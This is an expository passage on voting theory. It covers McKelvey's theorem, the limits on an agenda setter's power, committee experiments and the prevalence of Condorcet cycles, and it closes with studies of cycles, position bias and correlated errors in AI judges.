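In papers from 1983 and 1986, the second with McKelvey, Schofield tried to establish how many criteria it takes before a stable answer almost never exists when a given number of votes is needed to win. Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that the proofs were wrong and worked out the number of criteria that their method actually implies. Saari then settled the question by showing that, if q of n votes are needed to win, a judge's ideal point can be unbeaten, and remain so when preferences shift slightly, only if there are at most 2q − n criteria.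 The limit is one criterion for an odd panel under simple majority rule and three for a panel of nine that requires six votes.

The correction does not affect McKelvey's theorem, which applies whenever every answer is beaten by some other answer. The mistake was about how many criteria are needed before this is normally the case.

### What the setter needs

Feld and colleagues list the conditions a setter would need to exploit the theorem fully, and note that McKelvey had recognised most of them in 1976. The example shows how demanding these conditions are.

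The setter has to know every judge's preferences. Suppose Jun's ideal point is really (2, 2.5), half a km/h below what the setter believes. The first vote goes as planned, but in the second Jun votes to keep (2, −0.9), which is 3.40 from Jun's ideal point, because (−1.53, 1.45) is 3.68 away. Omar also votes against the move, so it fails 2–1, and the setter has to estimate Jun's preferences better and find another route.

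Judges also have to act on tiny differences. In the three votes, each change brings the answer at most 0.15 closer to the ideal point of any judge who supports it, and moves it between 1.9 and 5.2 further from the ideal point of the judge who loses. If the judges kept the current answer whenever the improvement was smaller than 0.2, all three proposals would fail. Human judges weighing a fee against a speed limit may well not notice such differences, or may not think them worth a change.

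The judges must also vote sincerely. This is a reasonable assumption if the setter reveals one proposal at a time, because the judges then have little information they could use to vote strategically. But they might still be wary. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, considers voters who refuse to support a change if a majority could then replace the new answer with one they like less than the original. Omar gains only 0.04 from the first vote and risks (−1.53, 1.45), which is 5.72 away. Under Rubinstein's assumption, he votes against the first proposal, so the sequence never starts.

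Rubinstein proves that with such voters some answer is always stable if the list is finite and nobody is indifferent between two answers. He proves the same for a bounded spatial model under standard assumptions. But he points out that an answer can be stable even when there is another on the list that every voter prefers, because enough voters to block the change are afraid of where it might lead.

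The setter must also be free to propose as many answers as necessary, however extreme, in any order. If the rules brought the starting terms, (2, 1), back for a final vote, they would defeat (4.66, 5.58) unanimously. The theorem also needs a continuous range of answers. When a panel chooses among four fixed texts, the setter cannot propose a new answer just short of a mirror image, and is again limited to the top cycle of a short list.

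### A path is not a prediction

McKelvey proved that a path exists. This doesn't mean that panels will follow one, although some readers have summed up the theorem as "anything can happen". Somebody has to find the right proposals and put them forward. The theorem also guarantees paths from bad answers back to good ones. Miller observes that real collective decisions look fairly predictable and stable.

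Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, object to treating the theorem as a description of politics. They argue that an equilibrium is a feature of a model, so its absence from a model of pure majority rule does not mean that real decisions lack a pattern. They imagine a committee whose decisions seem random until someone notices that each one matches the ideal point of whoever was in the chair, and that the chair rotates. Anyone who knew who held the chair could predict every decision, even though no answer is stable under majority rule. They also report that laboratory committees where cycling was free to occur did not behave as the theorem might lead one to expect. They conclude that other features of an institution, not majority rule alone, must be decisive.

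This is only partly reassuring for a panel of judges. If the chair's position explains the decisions, then agenda control works, and the decisions may look stable to an outsider only because the chair's wishes are stable. How far it works depends on how many votes a path takes, which the theorem leaves out. If Jun's ideal point were moved from (2, 3) to (2, 0.01), almost on the line between Ruth and Omar, there would still be no unbeaten answer, so a path from (2, 1) to (4.66, 5.58) would still exist. But the yolk would be tiny, and since its size limits how far outward each vote can move the answer, the path would take more than 500 votes instead of three.

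## What limits an agenda setter's power

Under McKelvey's theorem, a setter can move the panel from any answer to any other, given enough votes. Feld and colleagues worked out how much a setter can gain with each vote, and how much smaller that gain is when ordinary rules of procedure mean McKelvey's assumptions no longer hold. Their results depend on the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre is a kind of middle of the panel, and its radius, r, measures how far the panel is from having an unbeaten answer.

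### How far one vote can move a panel

Suppose an answer x lies at distance d from the centre of the yolk, which has radius r. In any given direction from x, a setter can win a vote only with answers that fall short of x's mirror image in the median line perpendicular to that direction. Every median line passes within r of the centre, so reflecting the centre in that line moves it at most 2r. Reflection preserves distances, so the mirror image of x is at distance d from the reflected centre, and therefore at most d + 2r from the centre itself. Each vote can take the panel at most 2r further out, so after k votes it is at most d + 2kr from the centre.

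For three judges, the yolk is the largest circle that fits inside the triangle of their ideal points, as Grofman and Feld (1992) illustrate in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice*. Ruth, Omar and Jun have ideal points at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 3), so their yolk is centred at about (2, 1.07) with a radius of about 1.07. The starting terms, (2, 1), are 0.07 from the centre, so three votes can move the outcome to at most 6.49 from the centre. The route that ended at (4.66, 5.58) reached 5.24, about four fifths of that limit. With so few judges, the formula tends to overestimate how far the outcome can move. If three ideal points form an equilateral triangle, moving the outcome from the centre to a point just under four yolk radii away takes at least three votes, although the formula would allow two.

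Moving inwards is much easier. A setter can move the panel from any starting answer to any answer nearer the centre in at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk. From (4.66, 5.58), the setter could move the panel to any point inside the yolk in one vote.

A panel of three judges is also unusually easy for an agenda setter to steer away from the centre. If the three are spaced evenly around a circle, the yolk's radius is half that of the circle. In Grofman and Feld's example of nine judges arranged the same way, it is only about 17 per cent. With those nine judges, a setter starting from the centre needs at least three rounds of voting to get as far out as any judge's ideal point. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in most panels, and probably to shrink as members join.

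### When proposals may not differ too much

When a setter moves the panel's answer a long way outwards, the route zigzags. The three steps that took Ruth, Omar and Jun to (4.66, 5.58) were 1.9, 4.2 and 7.4 long, and each crossed to another side of the yolk. A panel might have a rule, or just a habit, of considering only proposals fairly close to the current answer, and such a limit would rule out the longest steps. Feld and colleagues calculated what a setter could still gain if the yolk had a radius of 1 and no step could be longer than 6.

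| Current distance from the centre | Greatest distance after one more vote | Outward gain as a share of the 2r limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 4.58 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 6.08 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 7.81 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 10.58 | 0.29 |
| 15 | 15.40 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 30.20 | 0.10 |

Close to the yolk, the restriction makes no difference because a step of 6 is long enough to cross to the far side. Further out, the setter can only propose answers on the same side, and a majority rejects nearly all of those that are more distant from the centre. The setter can still move outward, but by at most 0.2 per vote at a distance of 30. Steps back towards the centre can be as long as the rule allows.

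### When the judges know the agenda in advance

The route also depends on sincere voting, which is less likely if the setter has to announce the whole agenda before the first vote.

When the nine judges voted sincerely, the chair got the fee (D) adopted by putting free use (A) against a ban (C), then the winner against licences (B), and then the winner of that second vote against D. The same order produces a different result if the judges look ahead to later votes.

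1. In the last vote, D would beat B by 6–3 but lose to A by 9–0 and to C by 5–4. Keeping B until then therefore means choosing D.
2. In the second vote, B meets either A or C. If it meets C, the judges are really choosing between D and C, and C wins 5–4. The three judges who like licences best vote against them here, because they would rather have a ban than the fee. If B meets A, the real choice is between D and A, and all nine judges vote for A.
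3. The first vote is then a straight choice between A and C, which C wins 5–4.

The city bans the robots. This spares it the fee, but four judges end up with their last choice.

Under this procedure, no other order would get far-sighted judges to adopt the fee either. This follows from Miller's 1980 result, because A covers D, meaning that A beats D and everything D beats. Political scientists have since used several slightly different definitions of covering, which Miller (2006) compares in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*. The answers that no other answer covers, here A, B and C, make up the uncovered set. In *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games*, Feld, Grofman and colleagues describe an uncovered answer as one that, for every rival, beats either the rival or something that beats the rival. The uncovered set includes all the answers that can win under some order, which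 are called the Banks set.

*Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, by Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast (circulated 1981, published 1984), applies covering to a setter who can choose which answers to put on the agenda. It shows that judges who look ahead along a fixed agenda never choose an answer that the status quo covers. The setter can get any answer y that beats the status quo or beats some z that does. In the second case, the setter announces a vote on y against the status quo, followed by a vote on the winner against z. If y loses the first vote, z will win the second, so the first vote is in effect a choice between y and z, which y wins.

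Each of the two links, from the status quo to z and from z to y, can move the outcome at most 2r further from the centre, so the result is never more than d + 4r from the centre. For Ruth, Omar and Jun the limit is 4.35, so the setter cannot reach (4.66, 5.58) no matter how many votes they add.

This limit barely constrains a setter who agrees with Omar. The setter can announce a vote between (2, 1) and Omar's ideal point, (4, 0), followed by a vote between the winner and (2, −0.9). If (2, 1) wins the first vote, Ruth and Omar will replace it with (2, −0.9), which is 3.90 from Jun's ideal point. Omar's ideal point is 3.61 from Jun's, so Jun votes for it in the first vote, even though (2, 1) is only 2.00 away. Jun and Omar then choose (4, 0) over (2, −0.9), so Omar gets his ideal point although the judges knew the agenda and calculated correctly.

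Shepsle and Weingast similarly concluded that the setter could usually get an answer at or near his or her own ideal point. Feld and colleagues object that Shepsle and Weingast's examples had only three voters. With nine judges evenly spaced around a circle, 4r is about 69 per cent of the circle's radius, so a setter who starts from the centre and shares one judge's ideal point cannot reach it. A panel needs enough members with varied views to benefit from this protection.

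### When the status quo comes last

Anglo-American legislatures normally vote on the status quo last. The final vote is then between the status quo and the option that survived the earlier votes, so an option can win only by beating the status quo directly. This holds for both sincere and sophisticated judges, since there is no later vote to anticipate. The limit becomes d + 2r, and a long agenda gives the setter no advantage over a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

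If (2, 1) comes last, Omar's ideal point loses to it by 2–1. The best answer for Omar that beats (2, 1) is close to (3.1, 1.35), which Omar and Jun support. It is 1.62 from his ideal point, compared with 2.24 for the starting terms, so he still gains something from controlling the agenda.

How much this rule protects a panel depends on how good the status quo is. *Experiments in Political Economy* (Palfrey, 2014) describes an agency that wants the largest possible budget and can make the voters one offer. If they refuse, there is no budget. Suppose the median voter wants a budget of £10 million and dislikes going over that figure as much as falling short by the same amount. That voter finds £20 million no worse than nothing, so the agency can get almost £20 million. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal generalised this example in 1978 to any status quo and any setter. When the median voter's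 favourite lies between the setter's favourite and the status quo, the setter can get an answer closer to their own favourite than the median voter would choose.

### What laboratory committees do

Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle of the panel's preferences. Most laboratory committees have ended there too. Later researchers have adapted the experiment that Fiorina and Plott designed for *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978). Sixty-five committees of five people had to choose a point on a blackboard. The two dimensions had no labels, and each member earned more money the closer the final choice was to their own ideal point. Each committee began at a point that paid everyone badly. Any member could propose another point, a majority could adopt it, and the meeting went on until a majority voted to stop.

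In fifty of the committees, the ideal points were set so that no other answer could beat one particular answer. Only ten of these committees chose exactly that answer, but the results clustered around it, more tightly when the stakes were higher. In the other fifteen, Fiorina and Plott shifted one ideal point slightly so that every answer could be beaten. Palfrey reports that these committees still ended in much the same area. Their results varied less than half as much as those of the low-paid committees that had an unbeatable answer.

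The size of the yolk can explain this, because a slight shift in one ideal point creates only a small yolk. But nobody controlled the agenda in these committees, so while they are good evidence that outcomes under majority rule seldom move far without a setter, they are weak evidence about what a determined setter could do.

Later experiments have mostly produced the same results, including some with committees of 23 to 45 members. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) used two of the original sets of ideal points but asked each committee to decide repeatedly. The choices drifted away from the unbeaten answer over the experiment. As before, whether an unbeaten answer existed made no noticeable difference.

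The uncovered set offers a more general prediction because it applies whether or not there is an unbeaten answer. In *A Theory Waiting to Be Discovered and Used*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2006) reexamined the older experiments and found that a large share of the results lay inside it. Palfrey finds this less impressive because, in many of the committees without an unbeaten answer, the uncovered set contains much of the set of answers that could not be improved for one member without hurting another, so almost any result would fall inside it. Where there was a unique unbeaten answer, the prediction was precise, but few committees chose exactly that answer.

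In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (2008), the same researchers reported new experiments with committees of five and 35 members. A large majority of the results fell in or near the uncovered set, and they moved with it when the researchers changed the members' preferences. The results were not necessarily stable, since majorities could still replace one answer with another, but mostly within that area.

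Self-interest and the uncovered set may not fully explain what panels choose. In an experiment that Palfrey describes, Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller gave ten small committees a list on which the unbeaten answer was different from the fair one, and eight committees chose the fair one. In *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, Sauermann argues that work on the uncovered set wrongly assumes voters are purely selfish, and tests this by varying how fair the available answers are while keeping the uncovered set in the same place.

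Stephen Salant and Eban Goodstein suggest another explanation for the eight committees, which is that members ignore differences in pay below some threshold. They estimated this threshold from their own experiment. With that threshold, the unbeaten answer and the fair answer were the only two in Eavey and Miller's committees that no majority would bother to replace. If judges generally behave like this, they would also ignore the tiny improvements that kept the three-judge route going.

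Change itself can also be costly. Roberta Herzberg and Rick Wilson charged every member of a committee whenever a proposal succeeded. Some committees then never left their poor starting point, and when there was an answer that no other could beat, results were more scattered around it. Reluctance to change makes it harder for a setter to steer a panel to a worse answer, but it can also keep the panel from reaching a better one.

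In an experiment reported in *Committee Decisions under Alternative Procedural Rules* (Kormendi and Plott, 1980), one member of each five-person committee acted as gatekeeper, deciding which proposals could come to a vote. Theory predicts that the committee will stop somewhere on the line between the answer that would be unbeaten without a gatekeeper and the gatekeeper's ideal point. The results fitted this prediction well, and they shifted when a different member held the power.

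Deciding when voting stops also gives a chair some influence over the result. Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, ran 49 committees of five with ideal points taken from Fiorina and Plott. Some committees stopped by majority vote, some after fifteen minutes, and some when the chair chose. The computer picked the proposer at random in every round, so chairs had no special control over proposals. Results were still more favourable to the chair when the chair decided when to stop, and voting could go on for more than three times as many rounds. Chairs who held out longer did not get results closer to their ideal points than other chairs did.

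### A setter who proposes in real time

The d + 4r limit assumes that the setter fixes the agenda before voting starts. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who sees the result of each vote before making the next proposal. In its model, the panel uses the amendment procedure for a known number of rounds, the judges look ahead correctly, and the setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals.

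Their opening example has the same pattern of rankings as the panel with the fee, so the delivery robots can illustrate it. Suppose the city currently allows the robots freely (A). The chair has no vote, but likes the fee (D) best, then licences (B), then a ban (C), and free use (A) least. Over three rounds, the chair proposes C, then B, then D.

1. In the third round, the chair will propose whatever he or she likes best among the answers that beat the current one. That is C if the current answer is A, B if it is C, and D if it is B.
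2. In the second round, suppose C is the current answer and the chair proposes B. If the judges accept B, they will get D, and if they reject it, the chair will propose B again and it will pass. They are choosing between D and B, and D wins 6–3. If A were still the current answer, the chair would propose C. Accepting it would lead to B and rejecting it to C, so the city would end up with B.
3. In the first round, accepting C therefore leads to D, while rejecting it leads to B. Again D wins 6–3, so C passes.

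The same six judges form the majority in all three votes. Four of them rank a ban last, yet they vote for it in the first round because rejecting it would lead to licences, which they like less than the fee. The city adopts the fee, although all nine judges would rather have kept the original rules. If the chair had been required to announce a fixed agenda, licences would have been the best outcome he or she could get.

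The same three proposals would pass if every judge voted sincerely, so the chair need not know whether the judges vote sincerely or look ahead. A panel with both kinds of judge might stop the sequence. If the four judges in the top row voted sincerely for A in the first round, and the three who like licences best looked ahead, assuming everyone else was looking ahead too, C would lose by 7–2. Ali and colleagues suspect that the result for partly sophisticated voters depends on how one models them.

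The theorem requires a condition called manipulability, which means that for every answer except the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority prefer to it. If this holds for a finite list of m answers, and nobody is indifferent between any two, the setter always gets his or her favourite with m − 1 rounds or more. If it does not hold, the setter cannot get that answer from some starting points.

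Suppose the chair still likes the fee best but prefers a ban to licences. The panel moves from the fee to the ban and stays there. Only licences beat the ban, and everyone knows the chair would not propose them in the last round, since he or she would rather keep the ban. If the chair had made a binding promise to propose licences in that round, the panel would have kept the fee.

In the spatial model, the setter's power depends heavily on the number of criteria. With one criterion, the setter cannot improve on any answer between the setter's own favourite and the median judge's. With two, manipulability fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the judges' ideal points. With three or more, it almost always holds, even if the judges nearly agree and the setter wants something far away. The setter may then need many rounds if the yolk is small, because each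 answer must beat the one before it, and so k rounds cannot take the panel beyond d + 2kr.

The setter needs fewer rounds if it can offer side payments. Ali and colleagues show that three rounds are enough when a proposal needs no more than two thirds of the votes. On a panel of nine that required eight votes, the setter could need nine rounds. The choice between the amendment and successive procedures makes no difference here, although it matters when the agenda is fixed.

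The setter also needs a deadline. Other economists have studied a version in which the setter can keep making proposals indefinitely. In that version, the chair who wants the fee gets only a ban. Once C is the current answer, the judges know that accepting B would lead to D, and five of them prefer C to D. With a last round, the chair can credibly stop at B, and the threat of licences persuades six judges to accept the ban in the first round. A setter may therefore gain by inventing a deadline.

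Ali and colleagues cite research showing that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy. This fits the theory but does not test its mechanism, since chairs have other sources of influence. The theory also assumes that one person has the sole right to make proposals, which no member of Fiorina and Plott's committees had.

A final vote between the surviving answer and the original answer, A, would limit even this chair's power. All nine judges would reject the fee, so the most the chair could get would be a ban.

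## How often a panel's majorities form a cycle

If judges vote sincerely in a sequential pairwise vote, a chair who controls only the order can change the decision only when no answer beats all the others. With an odd number of judges and no tied rankings, this can happen only when the panel's majorities form a cycle. Simple probability models suggest cycles should be fairly common, but surveys of real voters have found almost none.

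### When every ranking is equally likely

Suppose three judges rank A, B and C, and each judge is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings. This gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations.

A cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A requires at least two of the three judges to support each preference, or six votes in all. No judge can cast more than two of these votes, because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Every judge must therefore cast exactly two, and each preference must receive exactly two. This happens only if one judge ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. The three judges can hold those rankings in six ways. Another six combinations produce the cycle in the opposite direction, so the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6 per cent.

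The chance of a cycle rises to 7.8 per cent with nine judges and levels off at 8.8 per cent in very large panels. This limit can be calculated from the margins by which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In a large panel, each margin follows a bell curve centred on zero. Any two margins have a correlation of −1/3, because two of the six rankings move both in the same direction and four move them in opposite directions. A cycle occurs when all three margins are positive or all three are negative, which has a probability of 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), with the angle in radians, or about 0.088.

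More answers make a Condorcet winner less likely. In a very large panel, the chance that there is none is 17.5 per cent with four answers, 25.1 per cent with five and 48.9 per cent with ten. This chance approaches 100 per cent as the number of answers grows.

### Why the model misleads

Economists call this assumption the impartial culture. Gehrlein and Lepelley acknowledge in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences* that such models still appear in the literature, although empirical researchers often criticise them.

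The main problem is that, in the model, the population from which the judges are drawn is split evenly between every pair of answers. Which answer wins a majority then depends entirely on who happens to be on the panel, however large it is. If instead 51 per cent of the population prefer A to B, a panel of nine will have a majority for A only about 52.5 per cent of the time, but a panel of 10,001 will have one about 98 per cent of the time. Large panels reproduce the population's majorities, so they have cycles only if the population does. For large panels drawn from a population without a cycle of its own, cycles are most frequent when all rankings are equally likely.

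Real judges also tend to agree about how the answers relate to one another, even when they disagree about which is best. Suppose four judges in five avoid ranking B last, because they see it as a compromise between A and C. Each of the four rankings with B first or second then has a probability of 20 per cent, and each of the two with B last has 10 per cent.

| Size of panel | Chance of a cycle if all rankings are equally likely | Chance of a cycle if four in five judges avoid ranking B last |
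|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 9 | 7.8% | 5.8% |
| Very large | 8.8% | 0% |

In this population 60 per cent prefer B to A and 60 per cent prefer B to C, so a large panel is almost certain to have B as its Condorcet winner. With nine judges, the same amount of agreement removes only about a quarter of the risk of a cycle. Evidence from national electorates may therefore understate the risk for small panels.

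### Cycles in real votes

*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) is the largest study of such electorates. It uses surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021, with about 1,700 respondents per election. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings and compared every pair.

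None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but this cycle disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to correct for groups of voters it had missed. They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those far from winning, and found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets (0.06 per cent). Drawing new samples from each survey 10,000 times hardly changed the results.

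A cycle can be unlikely even when some contests are close, as they were in the Netherlands in 2017. Among the respondents, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only about 50 of the 938 respondents ranked GroenLinks above the VVD and the VVD above D66, so very few people could have helped to reverse both. Anyone else who helped to reverse one result would have left the other unchanged or strengthened it.

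Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. Voters mostly gave lower ratings to parties further from them on a left–right scale, and they seldom ranked a centrist party last. In the 2017 example, about 80 per cent of Dutch respondents fit this pattern. In about half of the elections, it took three underlying dimensions, rather than the left–right scale alone, to describe the ratings adequately. McKelvey's theorem does not cover a short list of parties, so it gives no reason to expect cycles in these elections, even with three dimensions.

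Earlier evidence was less one-sided. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting in a Large Electorate*, found a real cycle in a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. Van Deemen (2014) surveyed the literature, counted 25 cycles in 265 elections of various sizes (about 9 per cent), and concluded that the question was unsettled. That percentage is probably too high for elections in general, because researchers who find a cycle have more reason to publish. Barbaro and Kurella know of only two other national elections in which earlier researchers found a likely cycle: Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

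The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare and of little practical importance, and that nearly every well-known example, including those Riker relied on, was mistaken or open to dispute. The later data support him on how often cycles occur in national elections, where parties want to attract voters and have no reason to position themselves so that majorities form a cycle. The data are weaker evidence about a committee in which someone adds an answer to create a cycle.

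### Whether discussion helps

A panel usually hears arguments before it votes, and these may change how its judges rank the answers. Discussion could prevent cycles even if the judges still disagree about which answer is best. If they agree on a line along which to place the answers, Black's condition rules out a cycle on a panel with an odd number of judges.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this idea in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens receives balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in moderated small groups and questions experts. Participants ranked policy options before and after deliberating. For each set of rankings, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded the share it fitted.

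That share tended to rise after deliberation. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned more. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which policy was best, so growing consensus cannot explain the change.

A larger share of judges who fit a single line does not guarantee a Condorcet winner in a small group. On the panel that had to decide about delivery robots, the line from allowing to licensing to banning fits seven of the nine judges (78 per cent), but the panel's majorities still form a cycle. Moderated discussion also differs from a contest between debaters, because a moderator may help people see an issue in the same terms, whereas a debater who is losing on one criterion has a reason to bring up another.

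### How one judge can have a cycle

So far every judge has had a consistent ranking. But a single judge who compares answers two at a time may also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This can happen when the judge compares three essays on accuracy, clarity and brevity, each time choosing whichever of the two is better on at least two of these criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
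| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. Each criterion has the same role as a voter on a panel. If this judge compares two of the essays and then compares the winner with the third, the third essay will win, just as it would on a panel with a cycle.

Feld and Grofman worked out a spatial version of this idea in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (1990). They imagine a person with several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, who prefers whichever option is closer to most of these points. The mathematics is the same as for a panel. They call the circle that corresponds to the yolk the person's shell. If the shell has radius r, the person always prefers the option closer to its centre when the two options'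 distances from the centre differ by more than 2r.

For example, the ideal points of Ruth, Omar and Jun could represent three standards that one judge applies. The radius would be about 1.07, so even if the judge were inconsistent, they could never prefer an answer to another that was more than 2.14 closer to the centre.

Three options can form a cycle only if they are at fairly similar distances from the centre. Feld and Grofman compare this to tennis, where one would not expect the top-ranked player to beat number 50, number 50 to beat number 100, and number 100 to beat the top-ranked player. They derive a limit from the circle that passes through all three options. When the options form an equilateral triangle, a cycle is possible only if the centre of that circle is less than 2r from the centre of the shell.

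Their article is purely theoretical and doesn't show that people decide in this way. It makes the testable prediction that a judge's cycles should involve answers of similar merit. It also implies that the majority preferences of a panel of such judges have the same general form as a single judge's, so the panel's cycles may come from disagreement among the judges, conflicting criteria within each judge, or both.

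### Cycles in the verdicts of AI judges

AI judges are easier to test than people because a researcher can ask them to compare the same answers thousands of times. Published figures for their inconsistency range from under 1 per cent to 68 per cent, mostly because researchers counted different things.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo a standard set of 805 instructions and answers from other AI systems. For each instruction, each model judged three answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers averaged the results across the two orders and treated scores very close to one half as ties.

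With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the three verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of instructions, depending on which systems had written the answers. The rate was highest when all three systems were similarly good, as Feld and Grofman's model would predict. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was 21 to 23 per cent whichever systems were involved.

Most of these inconsistencies were not cycles. Xu and colleagues count a judge's verdicts as inconsistent if it calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. A person who cannot notice small differences would give the same verdicts. Without the option of a tie, the rate of inconsistency fell to between 0.3 and 2.9 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo, and to 2 per cent or less for GPT-3.5-Turbo. A judge who tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of verdicts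 are cycles.

The low figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo is not a sign of good judgment. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, affected at least one comparison on more than 96 per cent of instructions. Averaging the scores from the two orders largely cancelled this bias and left the answers close to a tie. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, then determined which answer scored higher. Such biases can keep the figure low, since a judge who always chose the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

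For GPT-4-Turbo, position bias can be separated from other causes of cycles. On 217 instructions in the test with three similar systems, the judge preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs, and its verdicts formed a cycle on only one of these instructions. On the other 588, where order changed at least one verdict, 22 cycles remained even after averaging. Real intransitivity therefore seems to exist but to be rare. The comparison may exaggerate the role of position bias, because order is also more likely to change verdicts when the answers are close in quality, and cycles are to be expected among close answers anyway.

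Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before its verdict raised the number of instructions on which order made no difference from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number with a cycle from 23 to 47. When it reasons in writing, the model may apply different criteria to different pairs, which is how the judge of the three essays ended up with a cycle.

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, 68 per cent for Qwen2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is the share of answers involved in some inconsistency when the judge compared seven answers to each question, so it is not comparable with a share of triples. Yu and colleagues recorded a tie if the judge's preference changed with the order of presentation. If A beats B in both orders, but the verdicts on A against C and on B against C depend on order, all three answers count as inconsistent although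 they do not form a cycle. With seven answers, a few such ties can make most of the answers count as inconsistent.

Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller model to judge by imitating Qwen2.5-Max. When they removed the roughly one-fifth of verdicts that conflicted with a consistent ranking before training, the share of answers involved in inconsistencies fell from 64 to 51 per cent. Agreement with human judges rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent, so making a judge more consistent apparently does little to make it more accurate.

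In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, and which of two emergency patients to see first. They measured consistency with a statistic from 1940, ζ = 1 − T/T<sub>max</sub>, where T is the number of triples that form a cycle and T<sub>max</sub> is the largest number possible. With hundreds of cases, at most about a quarter of all triples can form a cycle, so the share that do is roughly (1 − ζ)/4. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.93, which means that roughly 2 to 5 per cent of triples formed a cycle.

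Position bias affected these cycles, because each pair appeared in only one order, chosen at random. Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of cycles stayed about the same as they included more cases. They took this as evidence that cycles are not limited to close cases, but the share would have stayed about the same whatever caused the cycles, because they drew the smaller groups at random from the same set of comparisons.

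They also ran the process twice, with different random selections of pairs, to see whether it gave the same final ranking. Llama made the most consistent comparisons on all four sets of cases, but Qwen produced the most stable rankings. A panel that wants a dependable result would have to check both consistency and stability, though neither check would reveal a judge who makes the same errors every time.

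### Why nine copies are not nine judges

Most of these models are small or several generations old, and newer judges are probably more consistent. Taking the majority verdict of many AI judges can remove the remaining inconsistencies only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this with juries made up of repeated runs of a single model. The juries compared pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The researchers estimated the correlation between the jurors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the jurors are always wrong together. On a test with deliberately misleading answers, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax's models.

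By a standard formula, n votes with an error correlation of ρ carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Nine copies of a Qwen3 judge are equivalent to about 1.05 independent judges, and nine copies of a MiniMax judge to about 1.4. The observed results fit this. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time alone, 47.5 per cent in a jury of three and 48.2 per cent in a jury of five. Independent voting would not have helped this model either, because it did worse than a coin toss, but juries of better models were also much less accurate than independence would predict.

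When a panel consists of copies of one model, a cycle is more likely to come from the model's own preferences than from disagreement among the copies. Condorcet's cycle requires judges who rank the answers differently, and copies of one model will seldom differ enough. If each copy has a consistent ranking and nearly all of them share it, their majorities will be consistent too. But if the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, nearly every copy will do the same, and the panel will have a cycle with large majorities at every step. Adding more copies will not remove that cycle, nor will it remove a shared position bias if all the copies see the answers in the same order. Even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in the study, changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

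Mixing models from different developers would make the panel less like a single judge. Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries were still less accurate than they would be if their members' errors were independent, so such a panel would be equivalent to fewer independent judges than it has members. If the models differ because they weight the criteria differently, the panel's majorities could again form a cycle, as those of the nine human judges did. The possibility of a cycle is an inference, since the juries compared only two answers at a time and the researchers did not look for cycles among three.

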